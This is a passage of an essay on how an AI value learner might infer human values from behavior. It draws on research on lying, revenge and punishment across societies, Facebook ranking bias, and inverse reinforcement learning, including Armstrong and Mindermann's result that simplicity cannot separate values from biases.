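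The norm people apply to particular lies is thus narrower than "never lie", yet they often profess the broader rule too. *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy* (Jensen, Levine and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to a wish to avoid harmful lies. People may approve of a particular lie told out of kindness and still prefer that everyone commit to unconditional honesty, because they worry about the other lies a more permissive rule would allow.

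A designer who wants a value learner to absorb human approval has to decide whether to ask people about lying in general or about particular lies. The same person may say that people should always tell the truth and, a minute later, that it is fine to praise a friend's bad soup. Both answers may be sincere, since they answer different questions.

### Traces of the norm in practice

The lies recorded in DePaulo and colleagues' diary study partly follow the norm. Among both students and community members, about a quarter of the lies involved pretending to feel more positively than the person did, such as telling a cook that her muffins were the best ever. Pretending to feel more negatively accounted for 3 percent of the students' lies and 1 percent of the community members'. Lies meant to hurt or annoy someone made up less than 1 percent of the students' lies and about 2 percent of the community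 members'.

But participants told more lies to benefit themselves than to benefit others. Among students, 46 percent of lies served the liar and 26 percent served someone else, compared with 57 and 24 percent among community members. The self-serving lies were more often about pride or embarrassment than about money or convenience. One participant, ashamed that Ted had lost interest, told a friend that the two of them still liked each other. Levine's standards would excuse this lie only if it counts as trivial.

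Participants seem to have thought most of their lies were trivial. They rated the seriousness of their lies at a little over 3 on a scale from 1 to 9, and said they would tell more than 70 percent of them again. They also thought they lied less than other people their age. Most people can be right about this, though it sounds like self-flattery, because a few people tell so many of the lies that most lie less than the average.

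Participants also showed small signs of unease about lying. They felt slightly more uncomfortable while lying than just before, and they rated conversations that included a lie as less pleasant and less intimate. Among community members, 28 percent of conversations with lies took place by telephone, compared with 9 percent of those without. DePaulo and colleagues had predicted these differences, partly because people generally condemn lying. The evidence is only suggestive, since people may also lie more when a conversation is already going badly.

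The die-roll experiments provide stronger evidence that the norm affects behavior. A value learner that assumed people care only about money would predict that everyone claims the top payment, and would be wrong about most of them. To explain the reports, it would have to infer that something holds people back. The behavioral record therefore contains some of the norm, even if nobody tells the learner that lying is wrong.

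From the die-roll reports alone, a value learner could not distinguish a person who thinks lying is wrong from one who is afraid of looking like a liar. The reports also contain no lies told out of kindness, and they make small lies look normal. In 13 of the 23 countries that Gächter and Schulz studied, a statistical test could not distinguish the students' claims from those of people who all reported the better of two rolls.

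## Revenge

Brown lists retaliation among the human universals, and there is good evidence that people everywhere retaliate. Whether others approve depends on who retaliates, for what offense and how severely. If a man's brother is murdered, his relatives and neighbors may expect him to kill in revenge or to call the police, depending on the society.

*Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, 2013) traces Western philosophy's long tradition of condemning revenge to the Stoics and later Christian thinkers, who regarded it as immoral, irrational or both. In the twentieth century, social scientists added the idea that a desire for revenge indicates psychological dysfunction. Ethnographies do not support the assumption, easy to make within this tradition, that every people condemns revenge and takes it anyway.

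### Blood feud in two samples

Martin Daly and Margo Wilson's *Homicide* (1988) examined records on 60 societies in the Human Relations Area Files, the archive that Curry and colleagues later used. McCullough and colleagues report that Daly and Wilson found evidence of blood revenge in 57 of them (95 percent). A society counted if its records referred to blood feud or capital punishment as an institution, described particular cases, or at least reported people clearly expressing a desire for blood revenge.

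These kinds of evidence differ in what they imply about approval. If a society has an institution of feuding, people there presumably accept some revenge killings. A single case shows only that someone took revenge, and an expressed desire does not show even that. Capital punishment is closer to law than to revenge if a chief or council imposes it. The count of 57 is therefore much stronger evidence that people nearly everywhere want blood revenge than that they approve of it.

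Ericksen and Horton (1992) used a larger sample, the 186 societies of the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, and coded how each society handled killings, injuries and insults between members of different kin groups. The kin group might take up the feud, individuals might avenge the wrong themselves, or a formal authority might judge the case. In 90 percent of the societies, they found clear evidence that people either practiced feuding or individual vengeance or had formally outlawed it in favor of adjudication. In most of the rest (18 societies), the information was missing or conflicting.

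The 90 percent thus includes both societies that accept private vengeance and societies that ban it. McCullough and colleagues count the bans as evidence that revenge is universal, since a society is unlikely to outlaw something nobody does. That is a reasonable argument about behavior, but a ban is also evidence that the society does not approve of private vengeance.

Societies also differed in who could legitimately take revenge. In traditional foraging societies, individuals mostly avenged their own grievances. In tribal societies, especially those that prized manly honor, kin groups avenged their members' grievances. Formal adjudication tended to replace both where an outside power imposed the rule of law. It also tended to replace them where resources were good and people inherited property from their parents, perhaps because they had more to lose from a feud.

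Some peoples kill far more often than others. Chagnon's *Life histories, blood revenge, and warfare in a tribal population* (1988) reports that 44 percent of men aged about 25 or older among the Yanomamö of the Amazon had taken part in killing someone, though not every killing was revenge. In Corsica, vengeance was a recognized custom, but court records show that families rarely avenged a murder.

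### Avengers, bystanders and judges

Revenge is retaliation by the victim or by someone on the victim's side, such as a brother or a friend. Third-party punishment is punishment by a bystander whom the offender did not harm. In lawful redress, a recognized authority, such as a judge or a council of elders, decides what the offender must suffer or pay. McCullough and colleagues exclude punishment by judges and school principals from their definition of revenge because judges and principals act for an institution.

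Societies can provide lawful redress without a state. *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World*, a review of cross-cultural research on violence, reports that all societies known to anthropology have some peaceful ways of resolving conflicts, from public opinion and gossip to negotiation and adjudication. In half of these societies, the largest political unit was a single band or village when outsiders first described them.

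Revenge can also be the lawful remedy. If custom entitles a family to kill a murderer, the family may see no difference between revenge and justice. People who distrust the law may think similarly. The sociologist Elijah Anderson has suggested that deep poverty in parts of American cities undermines trust in the law and encourages a "code of the street" that prescribes personal revenge.

A 2003 study of St. Louis by Kubrin and Weitzer found the highest rates of retaliatory homicide in the most disadvantaged neighborhoods and almost none in the least disadvantaged. McCullough and colleagues caution that such neighborhoods may simply have more violence of every kind. Research on adolescent boys links attitudes to conduct more directly. Boys who said that violence was an appropriate response to insults went on to commit more violence over the following year.

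### Deterrence and forgiveness

McCullough and colleagues argue that humans evolved a tendency to take revenge because it deters future harm. Their account starts from the welfare tradeoff ratio, *w*, which is the weight an aggressor gives to the victim's welfare. If an act would bring him a benefit *b* and the victim a loss *c*, he goes ahead when *b* is at least *w* × *c*. If *w* is one half, he will impose a loss of 2 to gain 1. If it is zero, he ignores the victim's welfare. Toward an enemy it can be negative, so that he will accept a loss himself to do harm.

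The aggressor can give the same person two such weights. The monitored weight applies when the victim or the victim's friends might find out and respond, and the intrinsic weight applies even in secret. A worker who is careful around a feared colleague but insults him behind his back gives him a high monitored weight and a low intrinsic one.

Revenge raises the monitored weight. If an aggressor gained 2 from an attack and loses more than 2 when the victim retaliates, the attack leaves him worse off. This deters him from attacking again only if he expects the victim to retaliate again. Witnesses can also come to expect retaliation, so a reputation for revenge may protect someone from people who have never harmed him.

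But the aggressor may strike back, and revenge against a friend can destroy a valuable relationship. McCullough and colleagues therefore propose a second evolved system, for forgiveness, which inhibits revenge. People who forgive let the offender know that the act hurt them but that good relations can continue if it isn't repeated. This is meant to raise the intrinsic weight. The theory predicts that people will forgive more readily when the relationship is worth keeping and further harm is unlikely.

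Several findings fit this account. In a 1977 experiment by Diamond, an accomplice harshly criticized male students' essays, and the students later had a chance to give him what they believed were electric shocks. They chose weaker shocks if they expected him to have a turn at shocking them. In a 1982 study by Felson, street arguments between two men were twice as likely to turn violent when a third person was present, which makes sense if men retaliate partly to protect their reputations. McCullough and colleagues followed people for 100 days after someone had hurt them. Those who saw more value in the relationship forgave faster, even after the researchers accounted for apologies and how painful the offense had been.

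These results show that fear of retaliation can restrain people and that people forgive valued partners more readily, but they are weaker evidence that humans have evolved systems for these purposes. One commentary published with the article objected that revenge and forgiveness can have useful effects without separate adaptations for either, since anger and an ordinary ability to learn from consequences might be enough. Another suggested that revenge might come from a calculation that depends on personality and social circumstances. Others emphasized how culture shapes revenge, or argued that the theory should separate anger from hatred.

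The theory is also hard to refute. McCullough and colleagues classify an attack on a rude driver as revenge even when the two drivers will never meet again, because they think the revenge system evolved in small groups and can misfire among strangers. Revenge that deters nobody is therefore not evidence against the theory. Even a correct account of why people retaliate wouldn't establish whether they think retaliation is right.

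### Paying to punish in 15 populations

Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, tested both victims and bystanders. They recruited 1,762 adults from 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, and townspeople and farmers in Missouri. The stake in each game was one day's local wage. Players were anonymous and met only once, so nobody could gain by deterring a future partner.

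The experiment on victims used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of a stake and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Responders decided in advance which offers they would reject. Overall, 56.5 percent rejected an offer of 10 percent of the stake, giving up money to deny the other player far more. That rejection rate was below 15 percent in five societies and above 60 percent in four.

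In the bystander's game, one player divided a stake with a second player, who had no say. A third player, the bystander, received a sum equal to half the stake and could give up a fifth of that sum to punish the divider. If the stake was $100 and the divider kept $90, punishment reduced the divider's money to $60 and the bystander's from $50 to $40. About two-thirds of bystanders were willing to punish a divider who gave nothing. The share ranged from about 28 percent among the Hadza and the Tsimane of Bolivia to over 90 percent among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya.

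In every population, people became more willing to punish as offers fell from half toward nothing. But in 6 of the 14 populations of non-student adults, some responders also rejected offers of more than half, and they became more likely to do so as the offers grew more generous.

*Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (2023) calls the punishment of norm violations a human universal. Fifteen populations can't prove that, but they are diverse enough to make it plausible. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, quoted in The Psychologist, warned against reading too much into anonymous games. He argued that everyone knew everyone else in small ancestral groups, so evolution could not have adapted people to punishing anonymously. His objection challenges some evolutionary explanations of the results, but not the finding that people in all 15 populations paid to punish.

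Bystanders may be less willing to punish than victims. McCullough and colleagues describe an experiment by Carpenter and Matthews in which people could punish selfish members of their own group or of another group. Ninety percent punished nobody outside their own group, and participants spent about seven times as much on punishing members of their own group as on punishing outsiders.

### When people punish cooperators

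In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) gave 1,120 university students a chance to respond to punishment. The students came from 16 participant pools, each in a different city. They played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute to a common project. The project paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed, so each student earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, compared with 20 if everyone kept everything. But contributors got back only 0.4 tokens for each token they gave, so anyone could earn more by contributing nothing.

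The groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then spend one token to take three from another player. Many students punished free riders, the players who had contributed less than the punisher. But in every pool some students also punished players who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. In some pools, students punished these players as harshly as they punished free riders.

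Revenge explains at least some antisocial punishment. With all the pools combined, students who received more punishment in one round handed out more antisocial punishment in the next, even after the researchers accounted for contributions. The effect was clear in seven pools, weak in two and not statistically significant in the other seven. Players never learned who had punished them, but the large contributors were the most likely suspects. Herrmann and colleagues also consider other motives, including competitiveness, suspicion of people who seem too generous, and resentment of people who make others look bad.

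People cooperated less where antisocial punishment was more common. In Melbourne, the average contribution was 4.9 tokens without punishment and 14.1 with it. In Athens, it was 6.4 without punishment and 5.7 with it. Across the 16 pools, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and average contributions was −0.90. Punishment raised contributions in 11 pools, though some of these increases were only weakly significant, and made no significant difference in the other five.

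The researchers then compared behavior in the games with survey answers from each country about whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging are ever justified. Students punished free riders more, and cooperators less, in countries where people condemned these acts more strongly. They also punished cooperators less where the rule of law was stronger. These are correlations across a small number of countries, but they suggest that how people punish is related to what their society approves.

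A value learner could not tell these motives apart using only a record of who took tokens from whom. It would also need data on what each player had contributed and what happened in the previous round to recognize a punished free rider who is retaliating.

### Words, gossip, avoidance and blows

The games measure what people do. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues asked 22,863 people what they thought was appropriate. Participants read or watched ten scenarios, such as someone listening to music on headphones at a funeral or taking too much from a shared resource. They rated the behavior and four responses to it: an angry remark, gossip, avoiding the person in future, and doing nothing. The researchers measured approval of physical confrontation with two scenarios in which someone responded with force, once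 to a person depleting a common resource and once to a person who had insulted a man's mother.

The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate), adjusted for how each participant used the scale. The last column shows whether people in countries with higher median incomes approved of each response more (positive) or less (negative).

| Response | Average rating | Correlation with median income |
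|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.67 | 0.45 |
| Verbal confrontation | 2.61 | −0.36 |
| Gossip | 2.40 | 0.58 |
| Avoiding the person | 2.02 | −0.37 |
| Physical confrontation | 1.80 | −0.67 |

The rating for physical confrontation comes from different scenarios, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. The highest-rated response also varied by country. Doing nothing came first in 31 countries and verbal confrontation in 26.

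People nearly everywhere agreed that worse behavior justifies a stronger response. The less appropriate they rated a behavior, the more appropriate they rated confronting the person verbally, with an average correlation of −0.77. The correlation was −0.67 for gossip and −0.39 for avoidance. Countries differed more over which sanction to use. In countries where people approved more of physical confrontation, they also approved more of avoiding the offender but less of gossip.

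Participants also reported how often they confronted, avoided or gossiped about people who behaved inappropriately. Each response was more common in countries where people rated it more appropriate, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.60. Both measures come from the same participants, who may have described their conduct as better than it was. The samples were convenience samples that included many students. Most of the offenses were minor, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether people would approve of a revenge killing.

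### Who may retaliate, for what and how far

Societies that outlaw feuding transfer the right to punish a murderer from the victim's family to a court. People in these societies and people in feuding societies may therefore agree that a murderer deserves punishment but disagree about who has the right to impose it.

McCullough and colleagues also cite several studies in which people more readily forgave harm that was unintentional or unavoidable. On their account, an accident is weak evidence of how the person will behave in future, so retaliation has less to deter.

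Custom can also limit how far a feud goes. In Corsica, vengeance rarely reached beyond the nuclear family, and when it did, the avengers were correspondingly distant relatives of the original victim. Some peoples mark the end of a feud with a ritual in which the parties surrender their weapons. *Blood Revenge in Civil War*, which draws on ethnographic work and a global dataset, argues that insults to honor draw people into dangerous fighting, but that custom also provides ways to regulate and end the violence.

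A value learner that adopted the rule "people take revenge but think it wrong" would misjudge a family whose neighbors expect it to avenge a murder. If it instead adopted the rule "people approve of revenge," it would misjudge the many people who want a court to deal with the killer. It would also misjudge the family's neighbors if they thought the killer was a fair target but his distant cousin was innocent.

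## Learning from behavior: Facebook's ranking systems and the limits of inference

Social media companies already run simple value learners. A user's friends post more than the user will ever read, so Facebook ranks the posts, apparently in part by predicting which ones the user will react to. This treats what people do as a guide to what they want. But people may scroll past a post in less than a second because of the name above it, even if they don't approve of the habit.

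In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether ranking systems pick up users' automatic biases. Drawing on psychological research in which snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones, they reasoned that a system that learns from fast, automatic behavior should favor the user's own group more than one that learns from slower choices.

In the model, a post is worth some amount *u* to the user. If the post comes from the user's own group, the chance of a click depends only on *u*. If it comes from another group, the user acts as though it were worth *u* × (1 − *b*), where *b* is the bias, which is larger when the user chooses quickly. Suppose two posts, one from each group, are both worth 2, and *b* has invented values of 0.1 for slow choices and 0.3 for fast ones. The own-group post then has an 88 percent chance of a click. The other post has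 an 86 percent chance when the user chooses slowly and an 80 percent chance when the user chooses quickly. A system that ranks by clicks will put the own-group post first either way, although the user would value the two equally.

### Choosing movies against the clock

In the first laboratory experiment, 981 US adults looked through movie recommendations online and chose four movies they might watch. Each of the 42 movies came with a real review under an invented name that signaled the reviewer's race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the quality of the movies could not explain a preference for some names over others. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted only minutes.

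Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the reviewer belonged to their own group, a difference that could be due to chance. Rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely to do so, compared with a rate of about 18 percent for reviewers from other groups.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not repeat this result. The own-group advantage was 0.8 points without the rush and 0.5 points with it, and neither was statistically significant. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out an advantage of more than 2 points in either condition.

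Agan and colleagues appear to have published the study only as a working paper so far. But a trial registration with the same main title, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), describes a plan to repeat the experiment with 1,600 white men. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of at least 2.1 points between how much the men prefer their own group when rushed and when unrushed. The difference in the first experiment was 1.7 points, from a smaller sample, so it may well be partly due to chance.

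The researchers then built two ranking systems of their own, one from the rushed participants' choices and one from the other participants' choices. Each system used ten pieces of information, including the movie's rating and the race and gender of both the user and the reviewer, to predict which movies a user would select. The researchers tested both systems on one group of participants whose choices they had not used to build either. The table shows how many places higher each system ranked movies from reviewers in the user's own group.

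| Choices the system learned from | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Unrushed | About 1 | 1.9 |

All four differences were statistically significant, even though the men in the second experiment had shown no clear preference themselves. Agan and colleagues attribute this to averaging. Individual choices vary for many reasons the system cannot observe, and its predictions average out this variation, which makes a small difference between groups easier to detect. Ranking then exaggerates the difference. A system that predicts an 18.5 percent chance of a click for one movie and 18 percent for another will always rank the first higher.

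By the same mechanism, if own-group reviewers happened to do slightly better in the choices a system learned from, the system would consistently favor them even if the participants had no bias. The second experiment is therefore good evidence that a ranking can be biased when bias in the choices is too small to detect, but weaker evidence that the ranking revealed a hidden bias in the men.

### News Feed and People You May Know

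Facebook offered a test outside the laboratory because it runs two ranking systems that learn from different behavior. News Feed ranks posts, and people mostly react to those quickly as they scroll. People You May Know suggests new friends, and people usually think harder before they add one. In a survey of 300 US users, respondents reported more deliberation about adding friends than about reacting to posts on all nine of the researchers' measures. The overall difference was a modest 0.22 standard deviations on a simple index.

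The researchers audited both systems from the outside because they had no access to Facebook's code. They interviewed 662 US users over Zoom and recorded the first 60 posts in each user's News Feed. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person, from 1 ("can skip") to 7, and the interviewers noted the poster's apparent race. For 436 users, they also recorded the first 60 suggestions from People You May Know.

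They then repeated the audit in India with 200 users, grouped by religion as Hindu or Muslim. The table shows how many places higher each system ranked people from the user's own group, after the researchers took the users' ratings into account.

| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| News Feed | 1.19 (standard error 0.21) | 1.11 (standard error 0.40) |
| People You May Know | No detectable difference | About 0.2, not detectable |
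| Largest advantage in People You May Know that the data allow | 0.19 | 0.84 |

News Feed thus favored the user's own group in both countries. The advantage of about one place in 60 was large compared with the effect of how much users wanted a post. In the US, own-group posts from the quarter users wanted least ranked about as high as out-group posts from the next quarter up. This comparison also suggests that News Feed followed users' stated wishes only loosely.

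The users' own ratings showed no clear preference for their own group in the US and very little in India. They had little reason to hide a preference, because the researchers did not tell them what the study was about. When the researchers asked 50 US participants to guess its purpose, none mentioned race. The result also held for posts by people outside the user's family, so Facebook was not simply giving priority to relatives.

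For 104 US users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. Posts from users' own group made up 44.7 percent of the ten they most wanted to see, 50.5 percent of the first ten that News Feed displayed, and 59.9 percent of the ten they had reacted to or commented on. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty because the system shows users fewer out-group posts than they would like, and users then pass over some of those they do see.

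The contrast between the two systems is clearer in the US than in India, where the data cannot rule out a sizable bias in People You May Know. Even in the US, deliberation may not explain the contrast, because the systems do different jobs, probably use different information, and the researchers asked different questions about them. Users rated how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much they wanted that person as a friend. An audit of the first 60 suggestions could also miss a system that left most out-group candidates off the list but ranked the rest fairly.

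### Deliberate choices and endorsed ones

Agan and colleagues use "preferences" as shorthand for what people would choose on careful reflection, though they concede that nobody can know another person's true preferences for certain. They also acknowledge that slow choices can be prejudiced, but claim that haste adds further bias.

A designer who went further and treated deliberate choices as endorsed ones would often be wrong in the three human cases. The managers of the Venezuelan oil laboratory met every year to agree on promotions that their own grading system was supposed to decide. A passenger who lies under oath for a friend has had weeks to think it over, and a family may plan a revenge killing for years. The time these people took does not show whether they approve of what they do or are ashamed of it.

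People can also endorse what they do quickly. Someone who returns a dropped wallet without stopping to think may approve of doing so more wholeheartedly than of anything he decides after a week of deliberation.

Users' ratings of posts come closer to approval than clicks or friend requests do, but they measure what people want to see, which is not a moral judgment. A user who wants mostly posts from her own group could think there was nothing wrong with that, or could wish that she didn't want them.

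Two of the economists behind the Facebook study have since described a more demanding standard. *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes algorithms that help people work out what they would choose using their most considered judgment and all the information available at the time. This standard is close to reflective approval, and meeting it takes more than extra time to decide. For example, a manager who spends a month deciding to hire his nephew may never consider how the other candidates would see the decision.

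Agan and colleagues suggest two fixes for ranking systems. One is to survey a small sample of users about what they want, learn which kinds of post get more or fewer clicks than their answers predict, and correct the ranking accordingly. The platform would not have to decide in advance which groups to protect, because the system would find any kind of content that people click on less than they say they want to.

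The other repair uses behavior alone. A platform compares a quick behavior, such as pausing over a post, with a slower one, such as writing a comment. If out-group posts do worse on the quick measure than on the slow one, the platform treats the gap as a sign of bias and extrapolates to what people would do with full deliberation. This repair works only if bias shrinks as people slow down. If a manager favors relatives as much in the final interview as when he skims the applications, there is no gap, and the system would treat his favoritism as a preference.

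### From choices to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is a more general method for inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number for how good each outcome is, and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. The inverse method starts from a person's actions and looks for a reward that would explain them.

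Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, give the usual argument for learning values from behavior. Human values are complicated and often conflict, so designers who try to write them down will probably get some wrong, and a capable machine can magnify a small mistake. They imagine a household robot that knows the family pet is nutritious but doesn't understand what it means to the family. A robot that watched the family might notice that they feed the pet and do not eat it.

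People do not always choose what they like best, so the method needs a rule that allows for lapses. A common one is

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β*R*(*a*)).

Here P(*a*) is the probability of choosing action *a*, and *R*(*a*) is its reward. The larger β is, the more consistently the person picks the option with the highest reward. If β is zero, the person chooses at random. With two options, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other equals β times the difference in their rewards.

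Suppose a manager repeatedly chooses between a relative and a better-qualified stranger, and hires the relative 70 percent of the time. The odds are 70 to 30, and their natural logarithm is about 0.85. If β is 1, the reward for hiring the relative must exceed the reward for hiring the stranger by about 0.85.

One explanation is that the manager has a preference of 0.85 for hiring kin and does not care about merit. Another is that he values the stranger's better qualifications at 1, but a bias of 1.85 that he does not endorse pushes him toward the relative. Since 1.85 − 1 = 0.85, the two explanations fit his record equally well. So does a third, in which the 1.85 is a sincere value, such as loyalty to his family, that outweighs his equally sincere respect for merit.

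| Explanation | Value of better qualifications | Pull toward the relative | Choice that serves his values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for kin only | 0 | 0.85, endorsed | The relative |
| Merit, overridden by bias | 1 | 1.85, not endorsed | The stranger |
| Merit, outweighed by loyalty | 1 | 1.85, endorsed | The relative |

More observations would help with part of this. If the manager cares only about kin, he will hire the relative 70 percent of the time however good the stranger is. If he also values merit, his choices will vary with the candidates' qualifications. With a pull of 1.85 toward kin, he will hire the relative 86 percent of the time when the two are equally qualified, but only 46 percent of the time when the stranger's advantage is twice as large as before. A system that saw enough hires could therefore rule out the explanation that he cares only about kin.

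It could never choose between the other two in this way, because they contain the same numbers and predict the same hires in every case. They differ only in whether the pull toward the relative counts as one of his values. That difference is what matters for a machine that screens applications on his behalf. If he endorses only merit, each relative it selects is a loss of 1 by his own standards. If he endorses loyalty too, each stranger it selects is a loss of 0.85.

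The value of β is also uncertain. If it were 0.5, a taste for kin would have to be worth about 1.69 to produce the same 70 percent.

### Why simplicity does not break the tie

When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to separate values from biases.

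Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation of someone's behavior into a reward and a planner, which describes how the person turns rewards into actions, including any biases. An explanation fits if the planner, given the reward, produces exactly what the person does. They show that for any behavior and any reward, some planner gives an explanation that fits.

Take a manager who always hires relatives. Three crude explanations fit him perfectly:

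- He is fully rational, and his reward is 1 for whatever he in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- He is perfectly irrational and always picks the worst option, and his reward is −1 for whatever he in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- He has no values, and his planner simply produces his actions without consulting a reward.

All three explanations are absurd as accounts of a person, but they are about as simple as an explanation of the manager's behavior can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the manager's behavior, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that behavior. Each of the three consists of that program plus a few extra lines, and the number of extra lines does not grow with the complexity of the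 behavior.

The true explanation has to generate the same behavior and also divide its causes correctly into values and biases. It can't be much simpler than the crude explanations and is probably longer, so a preference for simplicity gives a system no reason to pick it. A system that wrongly took the manager for perfectly irrational would infer that he hated every outcome he brought about, and would try to help him by doing the opposite of what he did.

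This result goes beyond the ambiguity of one record of hires, because it applies even to a system that knows what the manager would do in every possible situation. But it covers only what can be inferred from behavior and a general preference for simplicity. People often infer one another's values correctly because they bring assumptions about human minds that they did not get from watching the person in question. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs such assumptions too, and that observation alone cannot supply them. Agan and colleagues relied on such an assumption when they treated users' ratings, rather than their clicks, as the measure of what users wanted.

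### Putting known biases into the model

One reply is to give the system a model of people's mistakes in advance. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman modeled people who hold false beliefs or give in to immediate temptation, and used those models to infer preferences from choices.

In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person sets off toward a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the shop was closer to where he started, so if he had wanted doughnuts from the beginning, he would have gone there. A system that knows about temptation can infer that he preferred the café but gave in when he smelled the doughnuts, whereas a system that assumed he was rational would conclude that he wanted doughnuts. Evans and colleagues also asked people to interpret such choices, and the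 participants took temptation and false beliefs into account too.

The manager's record might contain similar clues. Suppose he writes a job description that fits the stranger, asks colleagues to interview both candidates, and then hires his nephew at the last minute. This makes more sense if he values merit but gives way under family pressure. If he instead tells his sister in January that her son will have the job, it is more plausible that he values loyalty.

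Both inferences assume that plans reflect a person's values better than last-minute changes do. That is reasonable for doughnuts, but a last-minute change might also be prompted by conscience. The designer must also decide which biases to include in the model. Psychologists broadly agree that people discount the future inconsistently, but not that helping a nephew is a bias. A designer who includes it has already decided what the system was supposed to learn.

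### Reactions as well as acts

Another reply is to observe how bystanders react. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) studies how people work out unfamiliar norms. In one story, Bailey leaves a tray on the table after a meal in a restaurant that has a station for used trays. Casey, who has been watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other story, one person drops crumpled paper on a city street and another can ask the first to pick it up.

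The 200 US participants judged how likely it was that a norm existed. They became less confident after someone broke the supposed norm, and more confident again if the onlooker objected.

Bayes' rule, which specifies how much to revise a belief given new evidence, gives the same pattern. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a norm against leaving trays, and diners leave them 30 percent of the time where the norm exists and 70 percent where it doesn't. When Bailey leaves the tray, the probability of the norm falls to 30 percent. Suppose also that onlookers object 50 percent of the time where the norm exists and 10 percent where it doesn't. If Casey then objects, the probability rises to 68 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a single complaint can outweigh a violation.

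Tan and Ong compared several models of how people might reason about this. In the most complete one, a norm affects actions directly and also shapes what people want. For littering, its predictions correlated at 0.93 with participants' judgments, compared with 0.77 for a model that ignored norms and 0.46 for one that ignored desires. The results for the trays were less clear, because the complete model and the model without norms did equally well, at 0.94, and two others did slightly better. People seem to use objections as evidence of norms, but the experiment does not show exactly how.

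Robots can also learn from objections. In *That's Mine!* (2019), Tan, Brawer and Scassellati describe a robot that uses apparent violations of ownership rules to infer who owns which objects.

A value learner would learn much more about the manager from people's reactions than from his hires alone, which might lead it to mistake a common offense for an accepted custom. If his colleagues protest whenever he hires a relative, there is probably a norm against it, and if they congratulate him, there probably isn't.

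But reactions are also behavior, so the learner still has to separate values from biases. A colleague may protest because she wanted the job for her own son. Staff who disapprove may keep quiet because the manager can fire them. A naive observer could infer a norm against generosity from the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found.

Even honest reactions reveal only the injunctive norm, not whether the manager shares it or whether his colleagues would still hold it after thinking it through. To infer either from behavior, a designer must also assume which of a person's motives count as values.

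### Starting from evolved drives

One possibility is that the deepest human values are those that evolution built in. Sarma and Hay propose that human values combine drives shared with other mammals, human intelligence, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. The shared drives include attachment, anger, anxiety, playfulness and love. Sarma and Hay draw on neuroscientists who have tried to trace such emotions to brain systems all mammals have.

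They suggest that a value learner could start with mammalian values as a rough guess at human values, then refine that guess by observing people. A system that starts from a better guess needs fewer examples and should make fewer harmful mistakes while it learns. For instance, before seeing its owners with their pet, the household robot would already expect them to be attached to some animals.

In the manager's case, this starting point would favor loyalty over bias, because mammals care for their young and often for other kin. It could also help the system infer why he made his choices. Sarma and Hay borrow from negotiation theory the distinction between a position, which is what someone asks for, and the value behind it. If one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and the other wants Italian because of the noodles, a Thai restaurant may suit both. Likewise, if the manager mainly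 wants his nephew to have a secure living, he might be just as happy to pay for the young man's training and hire the stranger.

Some proponents of an evolutionary approach go further and define human values as whatever preferences about outcomes evolution has given people, including moral intuitions such as a sense of fairness. Human values would then be a scientific question for a value learner to study, with a theory to explain why people hold them. The theory also predicts some mistakes. For example, people evolved to crave sugar and fat when both were scarce, and now overeat.

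This definition leaves open which evolved preferences should prevail. Mammals evolved anger as well as love, and McCullough and colleagues argue that revenge is also an evolved tendency. People may also have evolved to favor their own relatives and to resent others who favor theirs. When an evolved craving harms people, they usually want help resisting it, so even defenders of the definition have to give reflection some role.

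### Starting from considered judgment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. Where their wishes would still conflict after such reflection, the AI should not treat any of them as humanity's wish.

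This standard can distinguish the manager who would be ashamed of his hires from the one who would defend them. If a manager would still want to hire his relatives after learning what happened to the strangers he turned away and thinking about what he owed his employer, his loyalty counts as a value. Otherwise it counts as a bias, however often he acts on it.

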